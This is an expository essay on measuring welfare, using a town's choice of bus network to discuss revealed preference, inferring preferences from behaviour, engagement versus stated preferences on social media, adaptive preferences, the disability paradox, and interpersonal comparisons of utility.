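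Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that no test, including Samuelson's rule, can show whether choices are consistent without some knowledge of the person's mind. For example, a man boards a bus with one free seat and stands. The next day that seat and another are free, and he takes the seat he refused before. He could have stood or taken that seat on both days, and he chose differently, so he seems to break the rule. But he is being polite, and never takes the last seat. An observer who knows this will describe the first day's option as "taking the last seat", and the inconsistency disappears. The observer can't describe the options correctly without knowing about the man's manners, and his choices alone don't reveal them.

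Hédoin (2016) argues in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’* that newer versions of revealed preference theory escape part of Sen's criticism, but that the criticism still applies outside consumer choice and markets. A town's choice of bus network is outside both.

### What people believe they are choosing

Suppose a resident always walks instead of taking the new bus that stops near her house. She may dislike the bus, or she may not know it exists. Both explanations fit the textbook model of choice described in the chapter *Rationality preferences and utility theory*, in which people choose the option they rank highest among those they believe are open to them. If she has never heard of the bus, we can't infer from her walking how she would rank it.

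Beliefs also affect choices when people know their options. Suppose the bus is ten minutes faster than walking when it is on time and twenty minutes slower when it is late, and residents care only about travel time. Riding saves time on average if the chance q of an on-time bus satisfies 10q > 20(1 − q), or q > 2/3. A man who puts the chance at 60 percent will walk and his neighbour who puts it at 80 percent will ride, although they want the same thing.

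In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He agreed that theories should be testable, but thought economists had wrongly inferred that theories must not mention mental states. He thought this mistake was especially clear in game theory, where what a person does depends on what she expects others to do. For example, a commuter who would love a half-empty bus may avoid the bus because she expects everyone else to take it.

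The council can reduce this problem by sending every household a map and seeing who still walks. It could also offer people small bets on whether tomorrow's bus will be late, since the odds a person accepts indicate how likely she thinks a delay is. But the map only helps if people read it, and the odds they accept won't reflect their beliefs unless they want to win.

An economist who studies choices still has to make assumptions about people's minds. A travel card may show that a man rode to the end of the line, but not whether he chose to or was asleep. Sevilla points out that we distinguish choices from reflexes and sleepwalking by the mental processes we take to accompany them.

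### When the description changes the choice

People sometimes choose differently when the same options are presented in a different way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If a choice can depend on something so irrelevant, it isn't obvious which of a person's choices show what they want.

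In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed ranking options only where a person's choices are consistent. Roughly, option x counts as better than option y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, no matter how the options are presented. They showed that under weak assumptions these rankings never form a cycle, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other beats. They also showed that no criterion can settle more cases without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

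Suppose the council prints two leaflets, one about the new network's shorter waits and one about its closed stops. A resident picks the new network after reading the first and the old network after reading the second. Whichever leaflet she reads, she would choose either network over having no buses. The criterion therefore ranks both networks above no buses but does not rank them against each other. The council is deciding only between the two networks, so the criterion does not help it choose.

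The criterion is more useful with quantities. Suppose the most a resident will pay for a monthly pass varies between $40 and $55, depending on how the council advertises it. The criterion implies that she is better off buying the pass at any price below $40 and not buying it at any price above $55, but it gives no answer for prices in between. The less the advertising affects her, the narrower this range, and if it has no effect, the criterion gives the same answer as ordinary revealed preference.

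Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements. If one leaflet contained the wrong timetable, for example, the council could ignore the choices people made after reading it. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide which choices count. In a later paper, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim recommends the criterion because it needs no unverifiable assumptions about what people really want. Each refinement weakens that advantage a little. But without refinements, a mistake that someone makes under every description counts as her preference.

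### Three accounts of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer could not work out what a resident wants from her behaviour alone, even if he knew what she would do in every possible situation, including how she would respond to every leaflet.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number according to how much she wants it. The planner is the procedure that turns her goals into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions that the two produce together. If a resident takes the bus every morning when she could have walked, at least three explanations fit.

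| Account | Value of the bus to her | Value of walking to her | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| She always chooses worst | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| She has no goal | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit of taking the bus |

Everything else she does can be explained in the same ways. In the first account, her reward function gives 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. The second reverses both her goal and the way she pursues it, which leaves her behaviour unchanged. More generally, for any goal, some planner would turn it into exactly her behaviour.

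This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann measure regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one for her goal. Whatever a helper does, some goal fits her behaviour and makes the helper's regret at least half the worst possible.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Each account in the table adds only a line or two to such a description ("she wants whatever she does", for example), so all three are close to the minimum. A believable account would be longer because it would need more detail, such as her wish to get to work on time,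 her dislike of rain and how much she underestimates the time it takes to find her keys. Choosing the simplest account therefore favours the silly ones. It also can't separate the believable account from one in which she wants the exact opposite and acts so as to get as little of it as possible, because reversing both her wants and how she pursues them takes very little code.

The proof holds only for programming languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, because the length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued informally that believable accounts are more complex, but left this as a conjecture. The tie in complexity between a goal and its opposite does not depend on that conjecture.

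Further assumptions can help decide between these accounts. Machine learning researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but choose options that are better for them more often. This rules out the second and third accounts, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake. If a resident misjudges the time every morning and misses her bus, a program that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she likes missing it. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate the bias and the goal together. Researchers can also assume that some goals are more likely than others, for example that few people want to stand in the rain.

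Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot establish them. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so no behaviour can favour one over another. Asking her doesn't help either if her answer is just more behaviour, since an agent with reversed goals could also say "I like the bus". But once we grant some assumptions, we can test others. For example, if we accept that the resident wants to be at work by nine, we can find out whether she plans badly.

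Examining how a person reaches a decision might help show what they want. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are good. Or she may be attracted to Bob and call because his confidence makes her think he will win and be flattered. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it calculates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But one would still have to know that a variable named "cards" represents the cards. Researchers who look for pain in brain scans have a similar difficulty, which they deal with by trusting what people say about their pain.

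Nobody seriously thinks that the resident is trying to make herself miserable and failing. People routinely agree about what others want, so they must share many assumptions, which the council can reasonably use. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a man keeps meaning to buy a bus pass and never does, one councillor may say he procrastinates and another that he doesn't really want one, and even a complete record of his travel may not show who is right.

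### What people click and what they say they value

Many social media platforms assume that people want what they choose. They rank posts by predicted engagement, such as how likely a user is to reply to a post or linger on it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask how this could go wrong for a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or he may hope the host will move the bowl away.

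In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the reflective side still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough it gets nothing from further posts. The impulsive side goes straight on to the next post with probability p, whether or not the reflective side wants to. A post is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested, and the user gives up W, the value of doing something else. The expected number of posts in a visit is

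T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected benefit to the reflective side is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the user stays away. The platform can measure T, but not S.

For example, let v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0. The user views 10 posts on average and gains 10. Suppose the platform then changes its feed and the average rises to 19 posts. If the new posts hold the user's interest for longer (q ≈ 0.947), the gain is 19. If they are only harder to stop looking at (p = 0.9), the gain is 1. The platform observes 19 posts in both cases. If it then raises p above about 0.91, the user expects to lose by visiting and quits. Engagement therefore rises with p until it suddenly drops to zero.

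Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Most people would probably accept it for potato chips. It is less secure in general, because people may say they want what they think they ought to want, and people who have long gone without something may have stopped wanting it.

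Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

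Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. But users in the study rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets were also much angrier. Clicks were therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, and a slightly better guide to which tweets they said they wanted in general. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and the study recorded each feed at only one moment.

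Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by what each user said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Stated preferences may be a better guide to what people want, but following them could give people more of what they already agree with.

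Later work suggests the same. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. In experiments reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose how much weight their feed should give to different values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

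Some of the gap between what people say they want and what they choose may come from how researchers measure it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults a mock feed of eight posts and a fixed number of coins to divide among the kinds of content they wanted to see. The study recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. Because coins are limited and an extra click takes almost no effort, a person can enjoy an occasional silly story and still give all her coins to other content, without any conflict between what she does and what she wants.

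### Quitting alone and quitting together

People's choices can misrepresent what they want even when they think carefully, know all the facts and don't act on impulse, because each person has to take everyone else's behaviour as given. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

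They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer would then draw an offer at random. If the offer was at least as much as she had asked for, she could be invited to deactivate for that amount. Asking for more than she needed therefore couldn't raise her payment, but it could lose her the offer. The next question was the same, except that the other participating students at her university would also be asked to deactivate for money. Finally, each student said whether she would want payment to have all the participating students deactivate, including herself, or would pay to make it happen.

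| Average value of four weeks' access, to users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Quitting when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | −$24 | −$6 |

The first row shows the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users, and governments use similar figures to appraise policies. By that measure, TikTok is worth $55 to the average user, yet that user would give up $24 to have the whole group off it for a month.

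Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by separating two comparisons. Let u(1, X) be a person's welfare when she and a share X of other people use the platform, and u(0, X) her welfare when they use it and she doesn't. Her welfare when nobody uses it, u(0, 0), is set at zero. The first question measures u(1, X) − u(0, X), and the last measures u(1, X) alone. Taken at face value, the TikTok averages put u(1, X) at −24 and u(0, X) at −24 − 55 = −79. The average user would be better off if nobody used TikTok, but she keeps using it because being left out is much worse. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), their later summary for policymakers, fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist.

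The middle row of the table makes the trap look harder to escape. Even when other students would also be asked to quit, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to quit with them. So an agreement to leave together might collapse, because many people would like to be among the few who stayed.

Users disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on their platform's existence. When asked a simpler question, whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said yes. A month without TikTok on campus is not the same as a world without it, but the difference in responses is a reason to be careful with the exact figures.

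The group deactivation required two-thirds of the students at a university to join, and it never took place. Participants in the Instagram experiment had put the chance that it would happen at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which suggests that doubt about the deactivation did not produce the result. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Still, 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Students gave map apps a clearly positive value when asked the same questions, so the questions themselves did not bias everyone towards a negative answer.

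A family may buy a second car because the bus comes only once an hour, and it may come so rarely because so many families have bought cars. Buying the car shows that they prefer having it while their neighbours drive, but they might still prefer a town where everybody took the bus. Passenger counts have the same limitation. A woman who rides the new bus every day probably prefers it to walking with the new network in place. Her trips can't show whether she would rather have the old network back, because she can't choose it.

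## Is a person who gets what they want therefore well off?

Suppose the council learned exactly what every resident wants, and how strongly. It could then fill in the satisfied-preferences column of the bus table without inventing anything. But the column measures welfare only if people are better off when they get what they want.

Desire theorists think that getting what you want makes you better off. Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most of them also think satisfying a stronger desire does more good. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, contrasts this theory with a weaker view on which preferences are only evidence of welfare. They are good evidence if people aim to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will benefit them. A council that takes the weaker view can still count residents' preferences, but it has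 to ask when residents judge badly.

### Mistaken wishes and wishes for other people

A man signs a petition to keep the old bus network because he believes the new buses won't stop at the hospital where he has weekly treatment. In fact, they would stop there more often than the old ones. If the council keeps the old network, he gets what he asked for but spends longer travelling to hospital than he would have on the new one.

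A desire theorist can reply that the man has a stronger wish, to reach the hospital easily, which keeping the old network frustrates. This reply works when someone mistakenly wants a thing as a means to something else. It helps less when the mistake is about the end itself, as when someone longs for years to live by the sea and then finds that it isn't what she imagined.

People also want things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* discusses an example of Parfit's in which a woman meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and hopes he recovers. If he recovers years later and she never finds out, it is hard to believe that his recovery has made her own life better. A theory that counts all her desires implies that it has, so many desire theorists count only some of them.

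Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes a way to choose which of a person's desires bear on their welfare. He points out that people want things for someone's sake, and he counts only what a person wants for their own sake. A mother's desire for her child to win an award therefore bears on her welfare if she wants it for her own sake, but not if she wants it only for the child's.

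This could change which network comes out ahead in the bus example. The old network led by 1,000 points on satisfied preferences because 10,000 drivers each lost a point when their stop closed. If more than 1,000 of them want the stop only for the sake of an elderly neighbour, leaving out their points puts the new network ahead. There is a good reason to leave them out: including them counts the neighbour's welfare once for her and again for everyone who wishes her well. But a driver's signature on a petition doesn't show whose sake he signed for, and he may not be sure himself.

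### Learning to want less

A woman on the edge of town used to wish for an evening bus. After twenty years without one, she says she no longer wants to go out after six. She now has everything she wants from the bus service, although it hasn't changed.

The political theorist Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference, and compared it to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea against economists who measure welfare by satisfied wants. If people who have been poor all their lives learn to want little, a council that counts satisfied wants will think they need little. Suppose a well-off resident wants four buses an hour and gets two, while the woman on the edge of town wants one and gets one. The council would conclude that he has the stronger claim to the next bus, because only he has an unsatisfied want.

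In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum rejects preferences as a basis for political principles because they give no way to criticise the effects of "habit, fear, low expectations, and unjust background conditions". She describes women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who had not protested about it before a government programme encouraged them to. When she asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." Their later view is better evidence than their earlier one because by then they had lived both ways, even if the programme shaped their new wishes just as poverty had shaped the old ones.

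Assuming that deprived people don't know what is good for them would take this too far. According to a review of Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader warns against treating oppressed people as lacking autonomy. She thinks they often choose reasonably among the few options they have. On her account, an adaptive preference is a problem because it does not lead to a flourishing life.

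*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* considers a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially stable man as the only way to keep her alive. The paper argues that this is not an adaptive preference. She hasn't come to like the arrangement, and her options need to change, not her preferences. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, similarly thinks critics such as Khader misunderstand preference utilitarianism. A desire theorist needn't conclude that the mother is well off, because she would much rather have had enough food.

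The council could learn something by running an evening bus for a year. If the woman rides it from the first week, she probably wanted it all along and had stopped saying so. If she starts going out only after some months, and would then hate to lose the bus, her wishes had probably adapted to having no bus. If she never rides it, she may like her evenings at home, or she may be afraid to walk back from the stop in the dark.

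### What a better-informed person would want

Many desire theorists deal with mistakes by counting only what a person would want if she were well informed. Fumagalli distinguishes two versions. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability. Informed preferences require only accurate information about her options, careful judgement and reasonable consistency.

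A map could help a woman who doesn't know the bus routes, even though she would have no use for it if she were fully informed. Theorists therefore usually ask what the fully informed version of a person would want for her actual, uninformed self.

Nobody can observe this person's choices, because she doesn't exist. She may also differ too much from the actual woman to speak for her. Fumagalli quotes several critics on this point, including the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that someone with a radically different brain is "a different individual altogether". Another economist, Robert Sugden, calls the hope of reconstructing such preferences "a mirage".

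Fumagalli gives up ideal preferences but defends informed ones. Researchers can ask factual questions to check that people understand their options, track their eyes to see whether they looked at every option, and find out which choices they would make again. In experiments, people who noticed that their choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) were often willing to change them.

These methods work well for the man with the petition, because the council can show him the timetable, ask again and observe his actual response. They don't help with the woman who stopped wanting to go out, because she isn't missing any information. If the council says she would want an evening bus had she always had one, it is guessing what someone with a different past would want.

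The meaning of "informed" also matters. If being informed includes knowing the true theory of welfare, then what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she knew what was good for her, which is circular and doesn't explain what welfare is.

Hausman objects that finding out what people would want, however well informed they were, is different from finding out what is good for them. Fumagalli replies, in part, that people generally do better when they satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences. That is a good reason to use such preferences as evidence of welfare, but a weaker reason to think that welfare consists in satisfying them, because we need some other standard to tell that people have done better.

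### Lists and capabilities

One can also judge how well off people are by what they have rather than what they want, as objective-list theorists do. Sen proposed looking at capabilities, which are what a person is able to do or be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. In the town, two residents spend every evening at home and may be equally content. One has a car and could go out but prefers television, while the other lacks that capability because they have no way to get back after six.

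The council can observe many capabilities without knowing how anyone feels. For instance, it can use the bus timetable to count how many residents can reach a doctor within thirty minutes. Capabilities depend on what people can do with their resources, which a list of resources such as John Rawls's primary goods leaves out. A wheelchair user, for example, can't get to work on a bus with steps.

But someone has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item counts. Suppose the new network raises the share of residents who can easily reach a job from 50 to 70 percent, and lowers the share who can easily reach a doctor from 90 to 80 percent. The new network is better if the two count equally, but the old one is better if reaching a doctor counts more than twice as much as reaching a job. We can't work out the weights from the timetable. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities,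 while Sen declined to fix one and left the choice to public discussion.

A list can also include things that a particular person gets nothing from. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, imagines Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure or happiness from writing and sees no value in it. Writing hardly seems good in itself for her, even if it is on somebody's list. The philosopher Peter Railton held more generally that what is good for a person must be able to engage her, at least if she were rational and aware.

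Hawkins applies this requirement only to the goods a person already has. The best choice for someone may be one she doesn't recognise as good, especially if its benefits come after a great change in her life. This seems right about the woman on the edge of town. An evening bus she doesn't want to ride does little for her now, but it may lead to a life she would value more. Capabilities are also easier to defend than a list of achievements, because she doesn't have to use the bus.

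### Why disabled people rate their lives higher than others expect

Many people who can't walk don't think they are worse off, although a list of what makes a life good would probably include being able to walk. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities in the 1990s, and 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said that their quality of life was good or excellent, a result the study called the disability paradox. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes that study and mentions an earlier survey in which over 70 percent of stroke survivors rated their health as good or excellent, although most still had some disability.

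There are four main explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real adaptation | Life got better as people adjusted | Mood recorded during the day recovers too |
| Shifted scales | People use the same numbers for a worse life | The ratings change but answers in fixed units don't |
| Outsiders' error | Life with a disability was never as bad as others imagine | Healthy people's predictions turn out too gloomy |
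| Lowered aspirations | People have stopped wanting what they lost | They want it again once they could have it |

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested the first and third of these with kidney-failure patients who depended on a machine to clean their blood. For a week, patients and healthy people used handheld computers to record their moods during daily life. The healthy people matched the patients in age, sex, race and education, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*. Riis and colleagues found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people predicted that they would be. With only 49 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it is strong evidence that outsiders overestimate patients' misery. Outsiders seem to think about the illness and forget the rest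 of the day, and they underestimate how far people adapt.

Shifted scales could still explain part of the result, because the patients were rating their own moods. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2013) looked for such shifts in 44 Dutch patients with spinal cord injuries. At three interviews, the patients marked their health on a line from death to perfect health. They also said how many of their remaining years they would give up to live the rest in perfect health. If someone with 20 years left would accept 12 years in perfect health instead, her health scores 12/20 = 0.6. A year stays the same length even if a patient changes what she means by a point on the line. At the last interview, the patients also used both methods to rate their health at the second interview as they remembered it.

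| Method | After admission | Before discharge | Back home | Before discharge, as remembered at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on a line | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Years given up | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Measured in years, the patients' health improved a lot, and they remembered their earlier answers accurately. Measured on the line, their health hardly improved, and they remembered it as worse than they had said at the time. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout conclude that the patients had changed how they used the line. But this change made a real improvement look smaller, while the claim that patients exaggerate their well-being requires a change that makes them look better off than they are. Some of the improvement was probably physical recovery, and the answers in years varied a lot between patients, so this is only modest evidence about adaptation.

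The gap between patients and outsiders can also appear when both groups answer in years. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* asked about 200 patients and 221 members of the public to value the same descriptions of the disease. The two groups agreed on mild forms, but for the most severe form the patients' average was 0.69 and the public's was 0.59. A shift in how patients use the scale can't easily explain this result. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* also concludes from earlier research that such shifts are not the main reason patients and healthy people disagree.

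Outsiders' ignorance isn't the whole explanation either. Some patients with bowel cancer have a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, which surgeons can sometimes reverse. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* reports that people whose stoma had been reversed gave life with a stoma a utility value 0.20 lower than people who still had one. Those who had had the reversal knew what living with a stoma was like, but they may have forgotten how well they had adapted. Alternatively, the people who still had one may have been making the best of it.

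There is less evidence about lowered aspirations. *Response shifting*, a 2026 review of interview studies, describes some people with spinal cord injuries who compared themselves with others and came to see their situation more favorably, and some who felt stuck. Someone who finds new things to value could give the same rating as someone who gives up on old ones. However, the Dutch patients had not stopped wanting what they had lost. Once home, they would on average have given up 31 percent of their remaining years for perfect health. Some of that is unrelated to their injuries, since the interviewers defined perfect health as full physical, psychological and social well-being, which few people have. The dialysis patients also thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill, according to The Psychologist.

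When people with a disability rate their lives, they may not be comparing them with how they lived before. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neurone disease ALS, found that they answered by naming the good things they still experienced, and treated the disability as a fact of life rather than weighing it against their earlier lives. If so, a high rating is a true report that a life has much good in it, but it doesn't show whether the disability made that life worse.

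On balance, people adapt more than outsiders expect, and differences in how people use rating scales probably explain only a small part of the gap between what outsiders expect and what people report. But suppose we knew that dialysis patients are as cheerful as everyone else and would still give up a great deal to be healthy. A hedonist would say they are as well off as healthy people, and a desire theorist would disagree.

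### The value judgement inside the measure

Psychologists report that long commutes go with lower well-being. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls this a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim about causes or correlations in which at least one term depends on a value judgement. To measure well-being, a psychologist has to decide what it is for a life to go well, and that decision limits what she can find. She can't discover that someone who complains constantly is doing well if she measures satisfaction, or that a tormented artist's life is going well if she measures pleasant feelings.

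Alexandrova warns that researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. She also warns that they may not notice they have made a judgement at all, like the British Treasury economist who insisted that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

Researchers could try to avoid the judgement by making their claims conditional, for example "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes reduce it." Alexandrova replies that they would still have to choose which conditions to study, and that value judgements come up throughout the research. She also thinks scientists learn about values from facts. Psychologists who saw what happened to children in orphanages had good reason to think that attachment matters to a child's well-being.

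Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends conditional claims, such as those that begin "if well-being is life satisfaction". Researchers could use the definition most people in a community accept, or report how many people accept each one, without relying on their own values. Whoever chooses the definition can still listen to what scientists have learned. Peters may be right about science, but the council has to decide whether well-being is life satisfaction before it can use such a claim to plan a bus network.

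Alexandrova proposes that researchers state their value judgements openly, then check whether the result depends on them. Often the result may not. Good measures of child well-being cover conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, and nearly every theory of welfare counts happiness, health and close relationships as good. *Do psychosocial factors modify the negative association between disability and life satisfaction*, a study of older people in Europe and Israel, found largely similar patterns whether it used life satisfaction or an index that fixes in advance what a good life includes. On both measures, disability was associated with a worse life, though less so at older ages. In the town, a shelter that keeps everyone dry is an improvement whether the council counts pleasure, satisfied wishes or capabilities.

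Alexandrova uses income as an example of how measures of well-being can differ. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their day-to-day feelings. That gap now looks smaller, because a 2023 study by Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers found that feelings also kept improving with income for most people. The measures are more likely to differ when people have adapted to a loss they would still like to reverse, as the dialysis patients had, or when they care about something they never experience, like the drivers who want a bus stop they don't use.

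When it does matter which measure is used, Alexandrova wants the people affected to help choose it. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed measures of national well-being were complete and well balanced. The final set included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, as well as life expectancy and education. She thinks the consultation roughly passes her test, although the office settled many disputes by including as many items as it could. That avoids leaving out what people care about, but someone still has to judge whether the country is better off if happiness rises while life expectancy falls.

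She would go further and hold deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens hears from experts, discusses the options with a moderator and tries to agree on a definition. The group would include the researchers, the officials who will use the measure and the people it will affect. She admits that this is expensive and might not work. It also can't show that the definition is true, and *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, her summary of her view, doesn't require it to. In the town, the council could at least ask residents whether the drivers' wish for an unused stop should count, before anyone works out which network the answer favours.

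## Can one person's gain be weighed against another's loss?

Suppose the residents agree on what welfare is, and the council knows how each of them would fare under each network. Suppose it also knows how large each person's gain or loss is compared with other gains and losses in that person's life. The council may still be unable to say which network is better for the town.

Which network gives residents the higher total welfare can depend on the units used for each person's utility, the number that stands for their welfare. Say one resident, Ann, has a utility of 4 under the old network and 6 under the new one, while another, Ben, has 7 under the old network and 6 under the new one. The total rises from 11 to 12, so the new network seems better. But the size of Ben's units hasn't been specified, so the council could also multiply all his numbers by 3. His utility would then fall from 21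 to 18 and the total from 25 to 24, so the old network would seem better.

We can't tell from Ben's choices which numbers are right, because he would make the same choices in both cases. He prefers the old network to the new one either way. He has a car, so having no buses would put him at 5. Since 6 is halfway between 5 and 7, he is indifferent between getting the new network for certain and tossing a coin between the old network and no buses. After the multiplication, 18 is halfway between 15 and 21, so he is still indifferent.

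To compare the totals, the council needs to know how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's. It doesn't need to know what level of welfare counts as zero for each person, because adding 100 to all of Ben's numbers would raise both totals by 100.

### Why Robbins thought no observation could help

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins denied that science could determine how much one person's gain is worth relative to another's loss. He was attacking an argument for redistribution that most English economists then accepted. They reasoned that a person values an extra pound less as his income rises, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one should raise total satisfaction. Robbins replied that this conclusion requires comparing two people's satisfactions, which can't be derived from a premise about how one person values additional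 pounds.

Robbins wrote that if we disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another, we can ask him or watch what he does. But if we disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because each may insist that he gets more. Testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Correcting for how each man uses a rating scale doesn't settle the question either.

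*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) quotes an earlier, similar point by Jevons. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, we could never discover the difference.

Robbins accepted that people would go on making comparisons, but he objected to calling them science. He noted that Western democracies assume, for purposes such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, and he accepted this as a convenient assumption. If a man claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an "inferior" one, we could call the claim hateful, but Robbins thought we could not show that it was false.

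His contrast between one mind and two is less sharp than he made it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even one person's behaviour doesn't reveal what she wants unless we make assumptions about how she decides. Comparing people requires more assumptions of a kind we already need, so it's harder to reject these comparisons just because they need assumptions.

### Which comparisons survive a change of units

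List distinguishes three kinds of comparison. The first compares levels, as in "Ann is worse off than Ben". The second compares differences, as in "Ann's gain is twice Ben's loss". The third compares people against a zero that means the same for everyone, such as the point at which life is neither good nor bad, as in "Ann is above zero and Ben is below it".

List considers such a claim meaningful only if it stays true under every change to the numbers that preserves their information. The table is based on his but uses plainer words.

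| What the numbers tell us | Changes that preserve it | Levels | Differences | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's order of options | Stretch each person's numbers differently, keeping their order | No | No | No |
| The same, plus a shared zero | Do so without moving zero | No | No | Yes |
| Relative sizes of each person's gains and losses | Multiply by a different factor and add a different constant for each person | No | No | No |
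| The same, plus a shared zero | Multiply by a different factor for each person | No | No | Yes |
| One order for everybody's levels | Stretch everyone's numbers in the same way | Yes | No | No |
| Relative sizes in a shared unit | Multiply by one factor for all, add a different constant for each person | No | Yes | No |
| Shared unit and comparable levels | Multiply by one factor and add one constant for all | Yes | Yes | No |
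| Shared unit, comparable levels and a shared zero | Multiply by one factor for all | Yes | Yes | Yes |

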